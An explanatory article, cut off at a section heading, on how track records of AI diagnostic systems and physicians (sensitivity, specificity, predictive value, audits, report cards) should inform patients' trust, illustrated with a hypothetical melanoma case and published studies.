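# Track records as evidence for trust in automated diagnosis: how performance history affects reliance on AI and on physicians

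## What a diagnostic track record is

A diagnostic track record is a count of how many past diagnoses by a person or a system turned out right or wrong, with the errors sorted by type. It matters to patients because they can't inspect how an image-reading network works and are hardly better able to inspect a dermatologist's judgement. They can, however, ask how often either has been right before, and with what sort of patient.

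A hypothetical patient, Ruth, has a mole on her calf that has grown over the past two months and darkened along one edge. The official US list of warning signs for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, includes a mole that changes over a few weeks or months (ABC News, *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use*, 2026). An AI system can read a photograph of the mole, or a dermatologist can look at it. If the answer is "possible melanoma", the next step is a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. If the answer is "harmless", Ruth goes home. She has to decide how much to rely on either answer.

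### How patients now meet AI diagnosis

Clinicians often use diagnostic software that marks a suspicious patch on a scan or proposes a reading, which they then accept or overrule. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of this software as a medical device. Its public list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Most of the devices are for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

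Some devices make diagnostic decisions without a physician. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, describes DERM, a system that reads images of a lesion after a referral for suspected skin cancer. If DERM judges the lesion benign, England's National Health Service (NHS) can discharge the patient without a dermatologist reviewing the case. Higher-risk patients see a specialist sooner. Twenty-five NHS trusts already used DERM when the South East region began extending it to all 18 of its trusts in autumn 2026.

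People also use general chatbots for diagnosis. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. A quarter said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports a general wish for human oversight of medical AI, which seems at odds with this use. Many people therefore get diagnoses from a kind of system that no regulator has tested for the purpose, at least in the United States, where the FDA's list held no device built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, as of September 2026.

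### The counts inside a record

Scoring a diagnosis requires a reference standard, which is the test or follow-up that establishes what the patient had. For a mole, this is normally the pathologist's report. If 100 people each have a mole read and pathologists examine 30 of the moles, only those 30 readings can be scored until follow-up or later biopsies establish what the other 70 moles were.

Suppose pathologists do examine all 100 moles, and compare their reports with what one diagnostician (human or machine) had answered beforehand. The numbers are invented:

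| | Melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as melanoma | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Cleared as harmless | 1 | 72 | 73 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

- The base rate is how common the disease is among the people being diagnosed: here 10 in 100, or 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the diagnostician correctly identifies: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the diagnostician correctly clears: 72 of 90, or 80%.
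- Positive predictive value is the share of positive diagnoses that are correct: 9 of 27, or a third.

If someone tells Ruth that her mole looks like melanoma, she wants to know the positive predictive value. Of these figures, it transfers least well from one group of patients to another. If 100 more people join the group, all with harmless moles, the base rate falls to 5%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the diagnostician now raises 38 false alarms and 9 correct flags, so fewer than one flag in five is right.

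People often confuse these shares, and figures are often published without specifying which one is meant. According to Stanciuc, Skin Analytics, the company that makes DERM, reports from its own monitoring that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time. The 98% is a sensitivity. The 99.5% is probably not a specificity, although it sounds like one. The company counts more than 25,000 cancers among more than 250,000 patients, a base rate of roughly 10%. With a specificity of 99.5%, DERM would clear nearly everyone in the other 90%. Yet the company expects the NHS to discharge only up to a third of urgent referrals early, or up to 40% according to another figure in the same announcement.

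The number makes much more sense as the share of all-clears that were correct. If 10 in every 100 patients have cancer, and DERM misses 2% of those cancers and clears 40 patients, then an average of 0.2 of the 40 all-clears are wrong and 99.5% are right. That is still a good figure, but Ruth can't tell from it how often DERM raises a false alarm.

### The forms a record takes

The record Ruth can most easily draw on is her own experience. Years ago her dermatologist looked at two other moles and called them harmless, and nothing came of them. That is a record of two cases, neither of them biopsied. She more likely remembers how the appointment went. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) point out that patients probably cannot evaluate medical performance for themselves, and that their trust in clinicians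 is associated with perceived empathy, communication and knowledge of the patient, rather than directly with competence. Reputation is other people's experience, passed on without the number of cases. It may carry real information (a family doctor who has read a colleague's letters for twenty years has seen some of the mistakes), but Ruth cannot tell whether it rests on three cases or three hundred.

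Published studies supply the missing counts. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) summarises a *JAMA Dermatology* study in which a recent AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but did not match expert dermatologists. The meaning of "better than a doctor" therefore depends on which doctors were compared. Studies can also compare products that patients would otherwise know only from an app store. Northwestern Medicine researchers tested ten skin cancer apps on photographs from nearly 200 patients, and none met the accuracy benchmarks for both catching worrying lesions and ruling out benign ones. ABC News reports that one app had a sensitivity of zero for melanoma, missing all 20 cases confirmed by biopsy.

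A benchmark score comes from a fixed set of cases with known answers. For *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (2026), the dermatologist Magnus Lynch built a small benchmark of 200 lesions drawn at random from a public image collection, half of them safe to discharge and half not, each with a biopsy result. Lynch used it to test two leading general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and an image-recognition network that Google first published in 2015, which Lynch had adapted to skin images in about twenty minutes. Choosing from six possible diagnoses, the Google network was right on 125 lesions, and the general-purpose models on 84 and 85.

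These totals count every error equally. A model loses one point for calling a melanoma a harmless wart, and one point for calling a harmless wart a mole. The cases were also harder than everyday ones, as Lynch notes, because a benign mole gets a biopsy only if it has already worried somebody. A record's case mix is the kinds of patients and the difficulty of the cases behind it, and a clinic that sees mostly ordinary moles would have a different one.

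Routine audit means scoring diagnoses as they happen in ordinary care, like the monitoring behind DERM's figures. It comes closest to Ruth's situation because doctors actually referred the patients in it. Its weaknesses are that someone has to find out what happened to the patients sent home, and that the audit may not be independent, as with DERM, where the monitoring figures are the company's own.

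### Why an AI record and a physician's record differ

Lynch's test shows how easily an AI track record can be produced. The lesion images and their diagnoses were already in a database. Anyone with access to two systems can test both on the same thousands of stored cases and repeat the test a month later. A difference in their scores therefore cannot come from one system having had easier patients.

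An AI system's track record also applies to all its copies. When DERM assesses a lesion in one hospital, the result is evidence about its performance in every other hospital that runs the same version on comparable images and patients. Pooling these results can produce a record of 250,000 patients, more than any dermatologist could see in a career. But copies also share weaknesses. If a system misreads a certain kind of melanoma in one clinic, it will tend to misread it everywhere, so Ruth would learn almost nothing by submitting the same photograph to a second copy. She could learn more from a second dermatologist, who has had different teachers and patients.

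The record covers one version of the system. The Congressional Research Service explains that the FDA's rules are written for devices that the agency evaluates at one point in time and that stay largely unchanged afterwards, whereas makers of AI devices expect to keep changing them. A manufacturer can now get a plan for future changes approved in advance. After an update, Ruth can still learn something from the old counts, but they describe the previous version.

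A physician's record is personal and grows one patient at a time. A dermatologist who saw 20 melanomas a year would need five years to reach a hundred, and would be more practised or more tired by then. Unlike software, a physician has no version number to mark such changes. The record is also incomplete. When the dermatologist removes a mole, a pathologist determines whether it was a melanoma, but there is usually no such check on patients who are sent home. If one of them did have a melanoma, another clinic may diagnose it a year later without the first doctor ever hearing of it. False alarms are therefore counted far more reliably than misses, and nobody can calculate sensitivity without knowing the misses.

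Patients can more often find a figure for physicians as a group. A 2024 white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, which Stanciuc cites, reports that dermatologists correctly ruled out melanoma 98.9% of the time in face-to-face checks, against 99.8% for DERM at a similar rate of disease. The DERM figure describes the system that would read Ruth's mole, if the version is the same. The 98.9% is an average over many dermatologists, and Ruth's dermatologist may be well above or below it.

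For individual physicians, training and examinations substitute for the missing counts of diagnostic results. Regulators may take a similar approach to AI. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA floated a "competency assessment" for devices built on generative AI, loosely inspired by how physicians train and qualify. Devices would take benchmark tests, and their performance would then be confirmed in clinical use.

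### Trust, reliance and getting the degree right

Researchers use the word "trust" loosely. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of trust in medical AI. Only 15 defined the term, and no two definitions were the same. Some describe an attitude and others a willingness to rely on the system, so the same word is used for two things that Ruth needs to keep apart.

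Trust is the expectation that a source will be right or act well. Reliance is acting on a diagnosis, whatever one feels about its source. A patient may trust her dermatologist completely and still put off a biopsy because she is frightened. She may also dislike having a machine read her skin but act on its answer because the next free appointment is three months away.

Bracic and colleagues measured something close to this difference. They asked 3,000 US adults to choose between pairs of imaginary visits in which an AI system diagnoses a rash, and separately to rate their trust in each diagnosis. Trust and choice almost always moved together, with one exception. Telling people that the AI was about as good as a general practitioner raised trust more than a clinician's presence did, but the two had nearly the same effect on choice. Choosing a visit on a questionnaire differs from acting on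 a diagnosis, so the gap between trust and behavior could well be wider in real life.

Appropriate reliance means following a source as far as the available evidence of its accuracy warrants. Mertz and colleagues note that too little trust leads people to avoid a system and too much leads them to misuse it. The same applies to human sources. A melanoma may grow for months if Ruth dismisses a warning from a diagnostician with a strong record, or if she accepts an all-clear from a source that misses most melanomas.

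How much to rely on a source can also differ from one of its answers to another. Two in three flags from the invented diagnostician in the table are false alarms, so a flag is poor grounds for believing that the patient has cancer. It is still very good grounds for a biopsy, because an unnecessary biopsy does little harm compared with a missed melanoma. An all-clear from the same diagnostician lowers her risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 73. Whether she should stop there depends partly on what other care is available. She might reasonably want a second look if a dermatologist can see her next week, but settle for watching the mole if nobody can see her for a year.

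One patient's outcome does not settle whether relying on a source was appropriate. A source with an excellent record will sometimes be wrong, and a patient who followed it did nothing unreasonable. Someone who knows that an app missed all 20 melanomas in a test, but still accepts its all-clear on a mole as final, is relying on it too much even if the mole turns out to be harmless.

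## Finding a record, and what patients use when there is none

Ruth could start by looking up her dermatologist on the website of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. CMS's *Clinician Performance Information on the Medicare.gov Compare Tool* (2025) lists what the agency, which runs Medicare, publishes about individual doctors. A profile page can show star ratings on 62 standard quality measures, and a downloadable file covers 126. The figures cover care given in 2023, and many record whether a doctor took a recommended step, such as asking patients about tobacco. Two measures in the file concern melanoma. One shows whether a doctor has a system for recalling melanoma patients for check-ups, and the other shows whether the doctor shares the treatment plan with the physicians who continue the patient's care. Neither shows how often the dermatologist mistakes a melanoma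 for a harmless mole.

For most kinds of diagnosis, nobody publishes a track record, and usually nobody has compiled one. Colonoscopy and mammography are partial exceptions, though patients seldom see the results.

### Adenoma detection rates

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of a doctor's screening examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer, confirmed by a pathologist. The rate doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor overlooked. But if two doctors examine similar patients and one finds adenomas in 10% of them, the other in 40%, the first is almost certainly missing some.

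The rate also predicts patients' later risk of cancer. Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, studied 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 gastroenterologists at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large health system. The doctors' detection rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. The researchers counted "interval cancers", those diagnosed between six months and ten years after a colonoscopy. Among patients whose doctors were in the lowest fifth for detection rate, there were 9.8 interval cancers a year per 10,000 people, compared with 4.8 for the highest fifth. Over ten years, that is roughly 1 person in 100 compared with 1 in 200. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and the reason for the colonoscopy, the highest fifth's patients had about half the risk of an interval cancer and a 62% lower risk of dying from one than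 the lowest fifth's patients.

These patients were not randomly assigned to doctors, so differences between the patients could explain part of the gap. They probably don't explain most of it, because the risk fell at every step from the lowest fifth to the highest, and the pattern held for men and women and for cancers in both halves of the colon.

It is less clear how far up the scale the benefit continues. Corley and colleagues found that each extra percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer, with no sign of levelling off. Healio's *Improved physician ADR from a baseline of less than 26%* (2025) describes a Polish study of 789 doctors in which the benefit seemed to level off. When doctors who started below 26% raised their rates, their patients later had 31.8 cancers a year per 100,000 people, compared with 40.7 among patients of those who didn't improve. Among doctors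 who started at 26% or higher, improvement made no visible difference (23.4 against 22.5), although the margin of error leaves room for a modest one. Corley's Californian study also compared doctors with each other, while the Polish one followed changes in doctors' own rates. A patient can reasonably prefer a doctor at 35% to one at 15%, but has less reason to travel far to swap 40% for 50%.

*Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* (2026) repeats a much larger estimate, that patients of doctors with detection rates below 20% face 10 to 12 times the risk of interval cancer. This estimate comes from an earlier Polish study that, as Corley and colleagues note, included only 42 such cancers. Their own study included 712 and found no effect that large.

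Adenomas make a useful measure because they are common. A doctor who examines 500 people and finds adenomas in 30% has 150 positive findings, enough for a fairly stable detection rate. Interval cancers matter more to patients, but 712 cases among 136 doctors over 13 years is about five per doctor, too few to judge a doctor by.

The rate depends on who the patients are. US specialty societies now set a benchmark of 35% for all colonoscopies in people aged 45 and older. According to GI & Hepatology News' *Expert weighs in on ADR-A as a colonoscopy quality metric* (2026), people who come back for repeat examinations tend to have more adenomas, so a practice that sees many of them will report a higher rate. Rates are also higher among patients who have had a positive stool test. *Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* (2025) reports that the average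 hospital rate had reached 51.3% by 2019 in a programme that examines only these patients. MNGI Digestive Health, an American practice, advertises its 2025 average of 70.2% as double the national recommendation. The average doesn't show how much of it comes from the doctors' skill and how much from the mix of patients, or which doctors fall well below it.

### Who can see the rate

Medicare used to have a reportable measure of adenoma detection, number 343. MDinteractive's *2019 MIPS Measure #343* describes it as the percentage of screening patients aged 50 or older with at least one adenoma or cancer detected. Medicare dropped the measure starting in 2020. The Hospitalist's *Adenoma detection rate removed from 2020 MIPS, or was it?* reports that the specialty societies protested, calling it the only outcome measure of gastroenterologists' endoscopic skill then available for public reporting.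 The measure is not on CMS's 2023 list either. That list includes two measures from gastroenterology registries, but it gives only their codes, such as GIQIC23, which few patients would know how to look up.

Patients can ask the doctor, but few do. In a survey of 417 people having colonoscopies at three US centres, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 30% were familiar with the adenoma detection rate, while 88% knew the importance of a clean bowel, which patients have to prepare themselves. Joseph Anderson, who led the research reported by GI & Hepatology News, thinks it "important for patients to be informed about their endoscopist's detection rates" and encourages doctors to volunteer them.

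Publishing doctors' results might help even patients who never read them. In Peoria, Illinois, a local employer and a quality organisation published the colonoscopy results of 11 gastroenterologists at one private practice. Abdul-Baki, Schoen and colleagues (2015) found that the practice's detection rate rose from 34.3% before publication to 39.2% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, and rates may have been rising elsewhere too. If publication did cause the rise, it was probably because doctors looked more carefully. The study measured the same practice throughout, so patients switching between practices couldn't have caused it.

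### Audits of mammogram readers

US law requires mammography clinics to keep the kind of record that dermatologists don't keep. Under federal standards, which the FDA (2023) has updated, each clinic must follow up its positive mammograms and compare the radiologist's report with the pathologist's. *What data are facilities responsible for collecting and reviewing?*, a guide from the software vendor I-O Trak, explains that the clinic must analyse the results for each radiologist individually and for all of them together. The analysis must include the positive predictive value, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women and the share of women called back. It need not include sensitivity, which would require the clinic to learn of every cancer its radiologists missed.

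The clinic sees these figures. Government inspectors check that it has a system for recording them, according to a 2005 report from the National Academies Press. The rules don't require the clinic to show them to patients, so a woman can find out that the clinic tracks her radiologist's results but not what they are.

A patient might well want to know her radiologist's record, because accuracy varies widely. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (2008), 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, so easier cases can't explain the differences between them. Their sensitivity ranged from 63% to 97% and their specificity from 34% to 85%. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (2009) found large differences in real screening too, with sensitivities from 51.5% to 75.0% across 106,093 examinations.

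Experience, the credential patients can most easily look up, was a poor guide to these differences. In the 2009 study, a radiologist's months of experience reading screening mammograms had practically no correlation with the number of cancers they found. In the 2008 study, radiologists who routinely read mammograms caught no more cancers than those who didn't, but they raised fewer false alarms (66% specificity, against 56%).

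There is a decent argument against simply publishing each radiologist's figures. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* (2014) points out that these figures can be very imprecise because cancers are rare in screening. At the rate implied by the 2009 study, about 7 cancers per 1,000 examinations, a radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year would have about 15 cancers among them. Catching 12 instead of 9 would raise sensitivity from 60% to 80%, so a yearly ranking would partly reflect luck. Pooling several years of results would be fairer, but the radiologist's performance may change over that time.

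### Surgeons' report cards and online ratings

Heart surgery shows what patients do when records are public. These records cover deaths after operations rather than diagnoses, but they are about as relevant to a patient as a record can be. New York State began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery around 1990, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Pennsylvania followed with a free *Consumer Guide* that rated hospitals and surgeons.

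Schneider and Epstein (1998), in *Use of Public Performance Reports*, surveyed 474 people who had had bypass surgery in Pennsylvania within the previous year. Only 12% had known about the guide before their operation. Eleven people said the ratings had a moderate or major effect on their choice, and only four of them could give a rating correctly. Yet when interviewers described the guide, 56% were interested in seeing a copy, and 58% said they would probably or definitely change surgeons if theirs had a higher death rate than expected. That is easier to say after a successful operation than before one, when a patient may have a few days to decide, a cardiologist who has already recommended somebody, and only one heart surgery unit within reach.

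*The Predictive Accuracy of the New York State Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery Report-Card System* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) found that patients who picked a top-performing surgeon or hospital from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. Even so, good ratings did not bring surgeons or hospitals a larger share of patients, but surgeons with the worst results were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after a report came out.

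Pennsylvania's reports had somewhat more effect on where patients went. *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?* (Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues, 2011) found that poorly rated surgeons there lost patients, although poorly rated hospitals did not. Few patients in the 1998 survey had seen the guide, so referring doctors may have read it instead.

Online ratings are much easier to find, and 20% of patients in the colonoscopy survey had researched their physician's rating. However, these ratings are a poor guide to clinical results. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* (Okike et al., 2016) compared the online ratings of 614 heart surgeons with their patients' adjusted death rates and found a correlation of 0.06, which is close to zero. *Online physician ratings fail to predict actual performance on measures of quality, value, and peer review* (Daskivich et al.,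 2018) looked beyond surgery. It found that, for 78 physicians at one Los Angeles medical centre, ratings on five websites did not predict the centre's own performance scores or the opinions of colleagues.

Neither study measured diagnostic accuracy, but there is little reason to expect star ratings to track it any better. A patient can tell whether the doctor was late or rude. But a patient whose doctor called a melanoma harmless may give five stars for a quick and reassuring visit and learn of the mistake a year later.

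### What a patient can find about an AI system

Ruth ought to have a better chance of finding a record for an AI system, since one record covers every copy. The FDA posts a public summary of the evidence for each device it authorises. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined the summaries of 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. Only 24% reported sensitivity and 22% specificity. Almost half did not state the study design, and more than 95% gave no demographic information about the patients. Six devices had results from randomised trials. Some of these products only sharpen an image or outline an organ, so they may have no sensitivity to report, but that doesn't excuse the missing study designs.

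Published research fills some of the gaps. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen et al., 2025) reviewed 173 products on the European market and found peer-reviewed studies for 66% of them, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. Fewer than half of the papers were independent of the vendor. The scoring in such studies may also not be fair.

The best trials give strong evidence, but only about the specific arrangement they tested. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported results from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with nearly 106,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 when two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. These results are for radiologists working with one particular product, so a woman can't assume they hold at a clinic that uses another product or lets software decide alone.

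Some developers publish their own figures, as the maker of DERM does. Chatbot developers often offer a different kind of evidence. OpenAI (2025) released *HealthBench*, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria that 262 physicians helped to write. A high score means a model's replies met many of those criteria, for instance by asking for missing information or advising emergency care. The score is useful, but it doesn't measure how often a model's diagnoses later proved right. To judge a chatbot's reading of a mole, Ruth would do better with an independent test such as Magnus Lynch's.

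Once a device is in use, the public mostly hears about its failures. Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. The FDA also keeps a public database of reported malfunctions and injuries. These sources can give patients a reason to avoid a particular device, but patients can't calculate an error rate from them. Three reported misses could come from 300 uses or three million, and most misses probably go unreported because nobody notices them.

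To use any of this, Ruth would need the name and version of the system that read her photograph, its sensitivity and specificity, the number and kind of patients it was tested on, and some idea of who tested it. In 2026, a patient can sometimes find most of this information for a well-studied product. More often, at least one piece is missing, and a clinic may never mention which software it uses.

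### Past care and a doctor's word

When there is no track record, patients go by what they can observe. Berger, Håland and Solbjør (2025), in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, interviewed 18 Norwegian men whose doctors had used an AI tool that reads scans to help diagnose their prostate cancer. None of the men relied on the tool's accuracy figures. One said he trusted the hospital because a hernia operation, a knee replacement and a shoulder treatment at other hospitals in the region had all gone well. Others trusted the AI because the doctors did, particularly when the doctors explained it clearly.

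A good knee operation is almost no evidence of how well software reads a prostate scan, though it may be slight evidence that the health system buys its equipment carefully. A doctor's endorsement can be much better evidence, depending on how much the doctor knows about the tool's record. A radiologist who has used a tool for two years and seen the biopsy results knows something about that record, while one who started last month, after the hospital bought it, knows little more than what the manufacturer claims. A patient can find out how much the doctor knows by asking how often the tool has been wrong.

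These men had all agreed to the use of AI and had low-risk cancer, so they may have been more trusting than most patients. Several had only a vague idea of what the AI had done in their case. They relied largely on the doctor's manner, as Bracic and colleagues suggest patients generally do.

### Clear and confident wording

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, later published in *NEJM AI*, tested how far a chatbot's clear writing can substitute for accuracy when people judge medical answers. They took 150 medical questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public's questions, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI answers and put 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

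The researchers ran three experiments, each with about 100 people. In the first, participants tried to tell AI answers from doctors' answers and did no better than chance. In the second, they rated the trustworthiness of answers on a five-point scale without knowing the source. Doctors' answers averaged 3.85, low-accuracy AI answers 4.06 and high-accuracy AI answers 4.26. The difference between the doctors and the low-accuracy AI could be due to chance. Participants were also about equally inclined to follow the advice in all three groups. In the third experiment, the researchers labeled the answers at random. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labeled as written by a doctor, but the label made no difference for low-accuracy answers.

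The study doesn't show that people prefer bad AI advice to good medical advice. The physicians never sorted the doctors' answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. When six other physicians graded AI and doctors' answers without knowing which was which, they found no significant difference in accuracy. An AI answer could also be placed in the low-accuracy group with one "yes" and three "maybes" from the graders. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, notes that doctors write on such forums voluntarily and may aim to be useful rather than thorough.

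Physicians saw a clear difference in accuracy between the two groups of AI answers, but the public's average trust in them differed by only 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Participants said they understood both kinds of AI answer well (4.58 and 4.48 out of 5) and the doctors' answers less well (3.97). They may have taken an answer's clarity as a sign that it was right. Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but they also write better, so the remaining mistakes are no easier for a patient to spot.

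Confident wording itself affects how much people rely on an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine prefaced its answers with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Such hedging helps if a source does it mostly when it is likely to be wrong. If an AI or a doctor sounds equally sure of everything, patients can't use that confidence to judge which answers to trust.

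### Agreement between AI and doctor

Patients can also get two opinions and see whether they match. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms or get health advice, then surveyed 546 people who had used it for symptoms and had also seen a clinician. Interviewees said they used AI to judge how serious a symptom was, to prepare questions, and to understand afterwards what the doctor had told them. In the survey, people who felt that AI had helped validate a diagnosis tended to trust physicians modestly more. This association was slightly weaker than the one between trust and feeling that AI had helped them understand the diagnosis. Because the survey took place at a single point in time, people who already trust doctors may also be quicker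 to feel that AI has confirmed a diagnosis.

*AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 135 US adults had an online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which by design either agreed or disagreed. Agreement made the recommendation more credible. Disagreement made the case seem more uncertain and the doctor seem lazier, and uncertainty rose most among people who believe that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. Both effects appeared only when participants found Dr. Alex human-like. The university's account gives no effect sizes and mentions no group that heard from the doctor alone, so it's unclear whether agreement increased confidence or disagreement reduced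 it.

*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) did include such a group. The researchers asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a lung scan to screen for cancer, and randomly gave each person one of four results. Participants then rated their agreement with the radiologist's recommendation from 1 to 6 and chose between an immediate further scan and a repeat scan in six months.

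| What participants read | Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) | Chose what the radiologist advised |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: low risk, repeat scan in six months | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| AI and radiologist agree: low risk, repeat scan in six months | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist advises more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist advises less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 47.9% |

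Agreement from the AI did not raise participants' confidence in the radiologist, and disagreement lowered it only when the AI's assessment was the more serious one. Nobody had told participants how accurate either source was, so they weren't comparing track records. Many seem to have sided with whichever source advised more testing. That can be reasonable, because an unnecessary scan usually does much less harm than a missed cancer. But it means that a radiologist who correctly overrules an AI's false alarm will lose some patients' confidence.

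### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

A second source's agreement is evidence that a diagnosis is right only if that source is more likely to agree with a correct diagnosis than with a mistaken one. Even two sources with excellent records can fail to meet this condition.

Take the invented diagnostician from the table of 100 moles, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and scale the group up to 1,000 people, 100 of whom have melanoma. The first diagnostician clears 730 people, including 10 with melanoma, so someone with an all-clear still has a 1 in 73 chance of the disease. A second diagnostician with exactly the same sensitivity and specificity now looks at the same moles. How much a second all-clear is worth depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

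| | Melanomas both miss | Harmless moles both clear | Chance of melanoma after two all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second's mistakes are unrelated to the first's | 1 | 576 | 1 in 577 |
| The second misses 8 of the first's 10 missed melanomas | 8 | 576 | 1 in 73 |
| The second is a copy of the first | 10 | 720 | 1 in 73 |

In the first row, the second all-clear is very reassuring. In the last row it adds no information, because the second diagnostician is a copy of the first. It also adds none in the middle row, even though the second diagnostician there is not a copy and often disagrees with the first about harmless moles. This diagnostician clears 80% of the moles that the first rightly cleared (576 of 720) and 80% of the melanomas that the first missed (8 of 10). Agreement is equally likely whether the first all-clear was right or wrong, so it can't help Ruth tell which it was.

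The same holds for alarms. One flag from this diagnostician means a 33% chance of melanoma. Two flags mean 69% if the mistakes are unrelated, but still 33% if the second comes from a copy of the first diagnostician. If two diagnosticians with unrelated mistakes disagree, the chance is about 6%, which is lower than before anyone looked but would still justify a biopsy for most people. It would therefore be reasonable for someone in Ruth's position to lean towards the source that flagged the mole.

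Real sources share mistakes for ordinary reasons. A blurred photograph, or a hair covering the dark edge of the mole, hinders every system that sees the photograph and any dermatologist who sees only the photograph. An AI system that learned from dermatologists' diagnoses may also have learned their errors. Chatbots from different companies also tend to make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Three chatbots' answers about a mole therefore provide much less evidence than three independent opinions would.

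Two sources can also agree because someone has passed one's answer to the other. A dermatologist who sees "benign" on the screen before looking at the mole may examine it less carefully. A patient who asks a chatbot whether her doctor's diagnosis sounds right has given it that diagnosis as a starting point. If she leaves out the same symptom both times, the doctor and the chatbot have the same incomplete information.

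Ruth can ask the dermatologist to examine the mole itself, ideally with a dermatoscope, a magnifier that shows structures beneath the surface of the skin. She can also keep the AI's answer to herself until the dermatologist has given an opinion. If the two still agree, that is much stronger evidence than agreement between two apps that saw the same photograph. If they disagree, a biopsy lets a pathologist examine the tissue, which neither the AI nor the dermatologist has seen.

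## Checking what the record counted

Suppose Ruth does find two records, one for an AI system and one for her dermatologist. Both have read the moles of the same 1,000 people, and pathologists have examined every mole and found 50 melanomas. The numbers are invented:

| | AI system | Dermatologist |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94% | 88% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% |
| Melanomas found, of 50 | 47 | 44 |
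| Melanomas missed | 3 | 6 |
| False alarms among 950 harmless moles | 190 | 95 |
| Overall accuracy | 80.7% | 89.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 32% |
| Positive predictive value if only 5 in 1,000 have melanoma | 2% | 4% |

Overall accuracy is the share of all answers that were right. The dermatologist's is nine percentage points higher than the AI's, yet the AI misses half as many cancers. Harmless moles outnumber melanomas 19 to 1 in this group, so overall accuracy mostly measures how well a diagnostician handles harmless moles. Someone who called all 1,000 moles harmless without looking at them would score 95%, higher than either the dermatologist or the AI.

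Which record is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Choosing the AI over the dermatologist means 95 more unnecessary biopsies and 3 more melanomas caught, or about 32 unnecessary biopsies for each extra melanoma caught. Many people would accept that. In a group where only 5 in 1,000 have melanoma, the same choice would mean more than 300 unnecessary biopsies for each extra melanoma caught, which fewer people would accept.

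All this arithmetic takes the counts at face value. With a real record, Ruth would first need to know how somebody arrived at them.

### Who decided the true diagnosis

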